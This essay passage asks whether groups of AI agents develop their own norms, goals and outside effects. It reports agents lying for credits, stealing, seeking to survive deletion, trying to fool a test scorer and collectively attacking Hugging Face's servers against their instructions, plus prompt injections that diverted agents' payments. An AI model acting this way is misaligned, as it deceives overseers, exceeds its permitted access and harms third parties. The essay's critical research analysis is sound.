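The towns turned out so differently because they ran on different models, since all of them had the same prompt. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that its general character stayed the same, although the numbers varied. This suggests that each town's character came mostly from its model's training. If chance events among the agents had decided it, some Claude towns should have collapsed and some Grok towns should have become democracies. The published figures come from one representative run of each version, though, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement that the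 other runs were similar.

The mixed town gives better evidence that agents affect one another. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, broke no rules in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after Flora burned down its home twice, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice.

Kade's behaviour doesn't really support Emergence AI's interpretation that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Kade took more than 4,000 actions. Three were offences, all against the agent that had wronged it. If Kade had adopted a norm that theft was acceptable, it would probably have robbed other agents too. Another agent's actions did change Kade's behaviour, which is a real effect of interaction, but Kade responded with retaliation, one of the oldest patterns in human writing.

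In a stranger case, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was the only act of agency left that preserved coherence. Verdict quotes the company's description of this as the first recorded case of an agent choosing to end itself. The prompt can't easily explain the vote, because it gave every agent the ultimate goal of living and thriving. But the designers had provided the procedure for removing agents, and the model could have drawn on the many characters in literature who choose death over compromise. The vote would be more persuasive evidence of a new goal if Mira had voted the same way in several runs, while copies running alone in the same situation had not.

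Even in the orderly Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 messages in which agents begged for credits and claimed to have none, although records showed they had some. The rules forbade deception, but the prompt gave the agents a need for credits, so lying was a new means to a goal the designers had supplied.

In September 2026 the company released a sequel. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven towns that ran for 16 days while researchers introduced phishing attacks, false information and other shocks. In one scenario the agents believed a false report without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they thought that humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. This attempt to survive fails the test for two reasons: the researchers had planted the idea of a shutdown, and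 stories about machines that resist being switched off are common.

According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("A new disturbing simulation"), every town had developed its own way of talking by the end of the simulation. Agents that used GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those that used Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent.

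A private code would be a good example of a norm that nobody supplied, but hard-to-read language isn't evidence that the agents intend to hide anything. People who work together develop abbreviations that outsiders can't follow. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt warned that empty talk would use up energy, and if the sequel kept that line, short messages were a sensible response to it. Researchers could test for concealment by telling some groups of agents that humans were reading their messages and others that nobody was. Nitta would have a much stronger case if the agents became obscure only when they thought humans were reading.

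Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is an enterprise AI startup, according to Fortune (2026), and Verdict reports that it builds AI agents and systems for coordinating them. The company ends its account of the first experiment by arguing that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety systems. This is a reason to treat its interpretations carefully, particularly its talk of milestones, but it released the prompts and logs, so others can trace laws like the Inaction Tax to their source.

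### A social network for agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, attracted much more attention than any of these experiments. Its agents weren't really left to themselves, although nobody assigned them a common task or designed a town for them. This makes the large public network a worse place to look for norms that arise on their own than it seems.

According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people who set up an agent on Moltbook write files that specify its beliefs, personality, favourite topics and rules for posting, and the agent works within those limits. An agent that spreads manipulation or spam may therefore be doing what its owner wanted. Some people also got round the checks for agents and used the network for mass spam and for posts with hidden instructions aimed at other agents.

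An operator can instruct an agent to act independently. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with agents on Moltbook in which one set of rules, called "Maverick", grants the agent full autonomy and directs it to express opinions, start conversations and act without waiting for a human. If such an agent says that it thinks for itself, that statement can be traced to the rules in its operator's file.

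*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate what agents posted on their own from what people influenced. It sorted 226,938 posts into 158 topics and found that in several topics every post had human influence. A popular topic that looks like a spontaneous movement can therefore be the work of a few owners. The remaining posts may still reflect outside influence, because the agents that wrote them had human-written personalities and used models trained on human text.

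The study also found that agents mostly commented on posts by others that never commented on theirs. Only 1.09% of these connections went both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found more parallel reactions than sustained conversation, and suggests that the network is either a thin imitation of human behaviour or a kind of social life that differs sharply from ours.

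These figures make it hard to argue that the agents had developed norms and were enforcing them. Enforcing a rule requires somebody to notice a breach and respond, and it helps if the offender responds in turn. With so few mutual connections, an agent that broke a rule would seldom hear from the same critic twice. Votes could partly enforce norms without any conversation, because a community can push posts it dislikes out of view. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, a more unequal split than in human communities. But that would also happen if agents voted for whatever was already near the top.

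Influence over time is hard to establish for a similar reason. Researchers would have to show that an agent's posts moved towards posts it had read more than towards posts it hadn't. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that individual agents' posts varied so much that most agents had no consistent topic or style. When an agent's posts already vary this much, a change in them is weak evidence that other agents influenced it.

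Some patterns on Moltbook also appear in human communities, such as a few accounts and posts getting most of the attention. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days. The study couldn't confirm that every account was an AI agent, and it identifies the lack of a comparison with a human platform as its most important weakness. Without that comparison, a pattern that seems specific to AI agents may also be common among people arguing about AI online.

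### New order or replay?

Groups of AI agents may be starting to form a social order of their own, with conventions, laws and disputes that no person designed, or they may be repeating human patterns from their training data. A model trained on thousands of constitutions will write one when placed in a simulated town hall, just as it will write a sonnet when asked.

The replay reading explains most of the content, including the manifestos in *TerraLingua*, the laws in the Claude town and the opinions on Moltbook. It also fits the finding that a town's character depends on which model runs it. It explains less well which pattern appears and why it lasts. The letter a group agrees on can change from one run to the next. Agents in *TerraLingua* behaved differently when they could read what earlier agents had left, and Grok agents committed far fewer crimes when they had different neighbours.

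The evidence therefore suggests that the patterns mostly come from people, but that interaction can select one of them and keep it in place. That is enough for a weak kind of new norm, since nobody decided which convention the group should have. Human groups do something similar when they adopt one of several possible customs. There is much less evidence for a new final goal. The clearest candidate is Mira's vote, which happened once, in a town that people had designed to be dramatic.

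An experiment could distinguish the two readings more clearly. Suppose the ten programs often need to edit the same file, and only one can do so at a time. Whenever two of them try to edit it at once, a script randomly labels one "vop" and the other "dax". The programs could adopt the rule that vop goes first or the rule that dax does. Either rule would save time, and because the words mean nothing, the programs could not have learned a reason to prefer one from human text. The researchers first check that copies of the model running alone choose each rule half the time. They then start 40 groups with the same model, prompt and tools, and nobody intervenes.

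If the members of a group chose independently, all ten would pick the same rule only once in 512 groups, since the probability is 2 × 0.5¹⁰. The results could therefore help to show what is going on:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most groups remain divided | No convention has formed |
| All 40 groups agree on the same rule | The model has a hidden preference |
| Every group agrees, but about half choose each rule | Events within each group decided the matter |

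If 30 groups chose one rule and 10 chose the other, the model might have a weaker preference, as Llama 3.1 did for M. The researchers could measure this preference by giving a lone copy many invented histories and recording its choices. They could then use those choices in a simple simulation to check whether the preference and chance together produce a 30 to 10 split. If they do, the split needs no further explanation, although nobody could have predicted which rule a particular group would adopt.

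To test whether the rule was a norm rather than a shared habit, the researchers could replace the programs one at a time with fresh copies until none of the originals remained. They would also need to erase any note that stated the rule, so that newcomers could learn it only from how the others treated them. Then they could add a program that always pushed in ahead of the others. If the others refused to review its work, even though this slowed down their own, they would be enforcing the rule. The researchers shouldn't provide a tool for punishment or mention fairness in the prompt, because either would suggest the behavior they were testing for.

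Testing for goals requires a different version of the experiment. The researchers would leave 40 groups and several hundred lone copies without a task and record what each chose to do. If a group started a chess league, that would be unremarkable if a third of the lone copies did the same. A project that almost no lone copy chose would be more interesting, particularly if the group returned to it after the researchers deleted its records and offered it something easier to do.

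Human text would still be hard to rule out completely as a source of goals and norms. Researchers could use systems that had never learned from human text, such as game-playing programs trained from scratch, but they would then have to write a reward for those systems to learn from, which would give the group a goal from the start.

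## Whether a closed group can affect the world outside

Suppose the ten programs settled on a goal of their own and became good at pursuing it. If their machine had no connections, nobody read the message board and the engineer wiped the disk afterwards, their only effects on the outside world would be to use some electricity and give off some heat. Being cleverer wouldn't help, because a program has no empowerment over a thermostat it can't reach.

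Very few groups are sealed this tightly. If the engineer reads one line of the board, she may act on it, even if only by letting the programs run for another day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that large effects need some channel to the outside, which can be software, communication networks, organisations or human operators as well as a robot body. A model that produces only text can still affect the world outside if people act on the text.

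A closed group can also affect the world outside while it stays closed. Its members deal only with one another and with other software, but that software can include banks' payment systems and hospitals' booking systems. A group could empty an account or cancel an operation without communicating with a person. People who run a group usually want something from it, so they give it a source of data or a place to put its results, and these connections are also channels to the outside.

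### Software that other people depend on

The compiler that sixteen copies of Claude wrote had an effect outside the group only because Carlini published it. Any subtle fault in it could end up in programs that people build with it years after the last copy stopped running. The copies would have caused the damage but would be unable to see or repair it.

Agents can also disturb shared software while they are running, sometimes by accident. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a service that supplied software packages to AI agents in the company's research environment. Late on 4 July 2026, the agents used this service so heavily that it became unavailable. They had nothing obvious to gain from an outage. Four days later, agents using a fresh copy of the same service began the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

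### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

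In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its weaknesses can't be used in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents stuck on such tasks noticed traces of other agents in the shared package service. One agent left a request for help where others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

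The agents asked one another questions, shared what they had discovered and formed teams with others that had the same task. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an agent with much less budget left, then sent out hundreds of assignments. But these were only about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it directed often passed work on to others, so it didn't command the whole group. The agents also developed rules for asking one another to wait and for vetoing plans, but these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

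Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and believed that a second check would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. So hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI ran no such check, and Wijk and colleagues say the agents could have got a perfect score just by handing in the answers they had.

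That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, another reproduced it, and about 700 agents in all joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until a week later.

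### What the agents gained from one another

The board clearly widened the agents' reach. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, so every other agent on the board could use them. An agent could do some of this alone. In May, an agent in a training run had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. But in July, hundreds of agents could build on each discovery by one agent.

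Interaction also seems to have added some ability. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it never finds out how the answer was marked. Some agents arranged for a little information about the marking to reach the board after they had stopped. A lone agent couldn't do this however much time it had, because nobody would be left to use the information. These agents each controlled a separate attempt at the test, just as the two programs each held one key to a lock.

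There are reasons not to exaggerate this. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of the coordination may have distracted them. Nobody ran the same number of agents without a board, so we don't know how much of what they achieved came from working together and how much from making so many attempts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warn that this analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

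### Why they did it

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 had expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Understanding or getting access to the scorer was the main reason for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30. These two motives overlap, since an agent might want earlier records to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

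Either motive leads back to the goal of passing the test, which people supplied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and the instructions did forbid the attack. Many agents recognised that it was not allowed. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the agents were still pursuing the goal they had been given, just as a student who cheats to pass an exam is pursuing the goal that the school set. The incident shows that they had a great deal of autonomy in how they pursued that goal, but very little in choosing it.

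The best evidence of a goal that nobody assigned is that several agents took steps likely to ruin their own attempts at the test because the results would help the others, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to. Nothing in the task called for this, but it may still have come from people. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation didn't cover how training had shaped their behaviour.

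Researchers could put a version of the model without that training in the same situation and see whether it made the same sacrifices. They could also apply the causal test for a collective agent by changing how the test was scored and checking whether the whole group changed its behavior. The July records aren't enough to answer either question.

### Traces in later models

A group's output can also affect the world when later models learn from it. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when Liu and colleagues trained a small model on a larger one's games. It can also happen unintentionally, and the incident at OpenAI may be an example.

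On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in the shared package service asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents had built a new board. OpenAI reports that these agents had been through training while the earlier board existed. If agents that used the board had completed more of their tasks, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for one.

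This is close to the test suggested earlier for whether a group sustains its own habits, which was to clear the board and see what came back. The habit returned after the notes were gone, so the notes weren't sustaining it. Training could explain its return, but any capable model in the same position might also have done this. The agent that started the main board appears to have worked out the idea for itself, without knowing that others had opened a different board five hours earlier. OpenAI could compare the two explanations by running one of its models trained before May in the same environment.

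This channel is slow, and people control most of it because they choose what a model learns from. It could still spread a group's habits widely. Wijk and colleagues mention that the research model behind most of the incident might have produced training data for models that the public uses, but their investigation did not cover that question.

### Markets run by AI agents

Payments give a group a more direct way to affect people. Companies are already building systems that let agents pay for things. Google, for example, developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

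In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, tested what might happen when agents handle both sides of a sale. Their simulated market has up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses. The customers want Mexican food in one version and contractors in another. Agents can search, send messages, make or accept offers and pay. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so no real money changed hands.

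They scored each purchase by

U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. P is the price. For example, if a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. Buying the right meal for $18 earns 22 points, while paying $15 at a restaurant that lacks the outdoor seating the customer wanted loses 15 points.

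When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did less well with an ordinary keyword search. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

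The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors. In a real market, a restaurant might then gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better or charging less. That would affect restaurants and their customers even though nobody had chosen it.

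A single agent reading offers from a simple script would probably show the same bias, so this effect doesn't require a new ability or goal. The bias would matter this much only if a whole market of agents shared it.

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews or instructions aimed at the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, the planted instructions often diverted every payment to the business that used them. An agent that controls only text can therefore affect the outside world through another agent that can spend money.

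These were 2025 models in a market where no participant learned from experience. In a real market, customers would complain and businesses would develop reputations. The agents also worked for people, who supplied the orders and the budgets, so the results are better evidence of how far agents' effects can reach than of whether the capacity to act is their own.

### People who act on what agents write

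Agents can also act by asking people for help. During the July incident, some of them requested access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face and in a few cases received it, presumably from the datasets' owners. Another agent found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. In this case the group's own rule limited its effect on the outside world, but the agents carried on with the rest of their plans.

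The best-known example of people spending money in response to what a bot wrote is older. In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, set up an endless conversation between two Claude 3 chatbots. According to Know Your Meme, he later added a third bot, Truth Terminal, whose interest in an old internet shock video began with that conversation. Ayrey also gave Truth Terminal an X account, where it posted crude jokes and thoughts about existence. Helm reports in The Information that it had only a few dozen followers at first.

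Then the investor Marc Andreessen began following and chatting with Truth Terminal. On 9 July 2024 he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet the bot had posted. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes this as a one-time grant and reports that the bot had pitched him on launching its own token. About three months later somebody else created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, GOAT's market value rose to nearly $300 million and the bot's wallet came to hold more than $500,000.

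Many people heard that an AI had invented a currency and made a fortune. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrects this and reports Ayrey's admission that the bot was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion. People were involved at every stage:

| Stage | What the bots did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Two chatbots exchanged messages | Ayrey set it up and publicised it |
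| Truth Terminal | Took up a theme from the conversation | Ayrey built the bot and connected it |
| The posts on X | Wrote jokes and replies | Ayrey released the bot, and people read and shared its posts |
| The grant | Chatted with Andreessen and posted a wallet address | Andreessen decided to send the bitcoin |
| GOAT | Endorsed the coin after its launch | Somebody created the coin and traders bought it |

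The $300 million is also less impressive than it seems, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. Traders could produce a very large market value while spending far less.

Still, the bots made a difference. Ayrey had no background in cryptocurrency and said he was surprised by what happened. Traders were excited partly because they thought an AI was behind the coin, so the same posts under his own name would probably have attracted far less money. The two chatbots that began the conversation contributed least. They supplied a theme, which would have stayed in their conversation if Ayrey hadn't connected them to something that could post.

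### Acting only by writing messages

One could object that none of this was the agents' own action, because they only produced text, and people and other machines did everything else. Traders bought GOAT, Andreessen sent the bitcoin, and Hugging Face's servers ran the code.

But people often act through others. Suppose a warehouse manager works from home and does her whole job by writing messages. She writes that an order must leave tonight, a clerk prints the label, and a driver takes the parcel to Leeds. She never touches the parcel, but it would be odd to deny that she sent it. Dung measures efficacy by direct success in the physical world without human help, so the manager would score low for everything she does at work. That is a reason to doubt that directness matters as much as he suggests.

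The parcel's journey is her doing because she controls it. If she had named a different order, a different parcel would have gone. If the van breaks down, she hears about it and sends another. A newspaper columnist who praises a company's shares has much less control. Her readers may buy, and the price may rise, but she can't direct anyone to buy and she hasn't bought the shares herself.

Truth Terminal influenced traders, but it couldn't order them to buy anything, and they were free to ignore it. The AI copies that wrote the compiler had even less influence, because they had stopped before anyone outside the project used the compiler.

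The objection is least convincing for the July attack. Once an agent had sent a command to Hugging Face's servers, the command could take effect without any human decision. The agents saw what happened and changed what they did next. They affected the servers themselves in the same sense that a burglar who enters a stolen code into an electronic lock opens the door. OpenAI's staff share the responsibility because they set up the test and were responsible for the safeguards, but the commands were still the agents' own.

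The example of the manager shows less than it might seem to, though. Suppose the warehouse's stock system automatically sends the same message whenever an order is a day late. The clerk and the driver do what they did before, and the parcel still reaches Leeds, but hardly anyone would say that the stock system decided to send the parcel. Since the message and its effects are the same in both cases, whatever makes the manager an agent must be something about her.

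It can't simply be that she chose the goal, because the company wanted its parcels delivered before she took the job. But she can object to an order, refuse to carry it out or resign. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that did something similar when it judged the activity against Hugging Face malicious and decided to take no part. But the attack was the other agents' project, and the test's instructions already ruled it out, so this agent wasn't refusing anything people had asked it to do.
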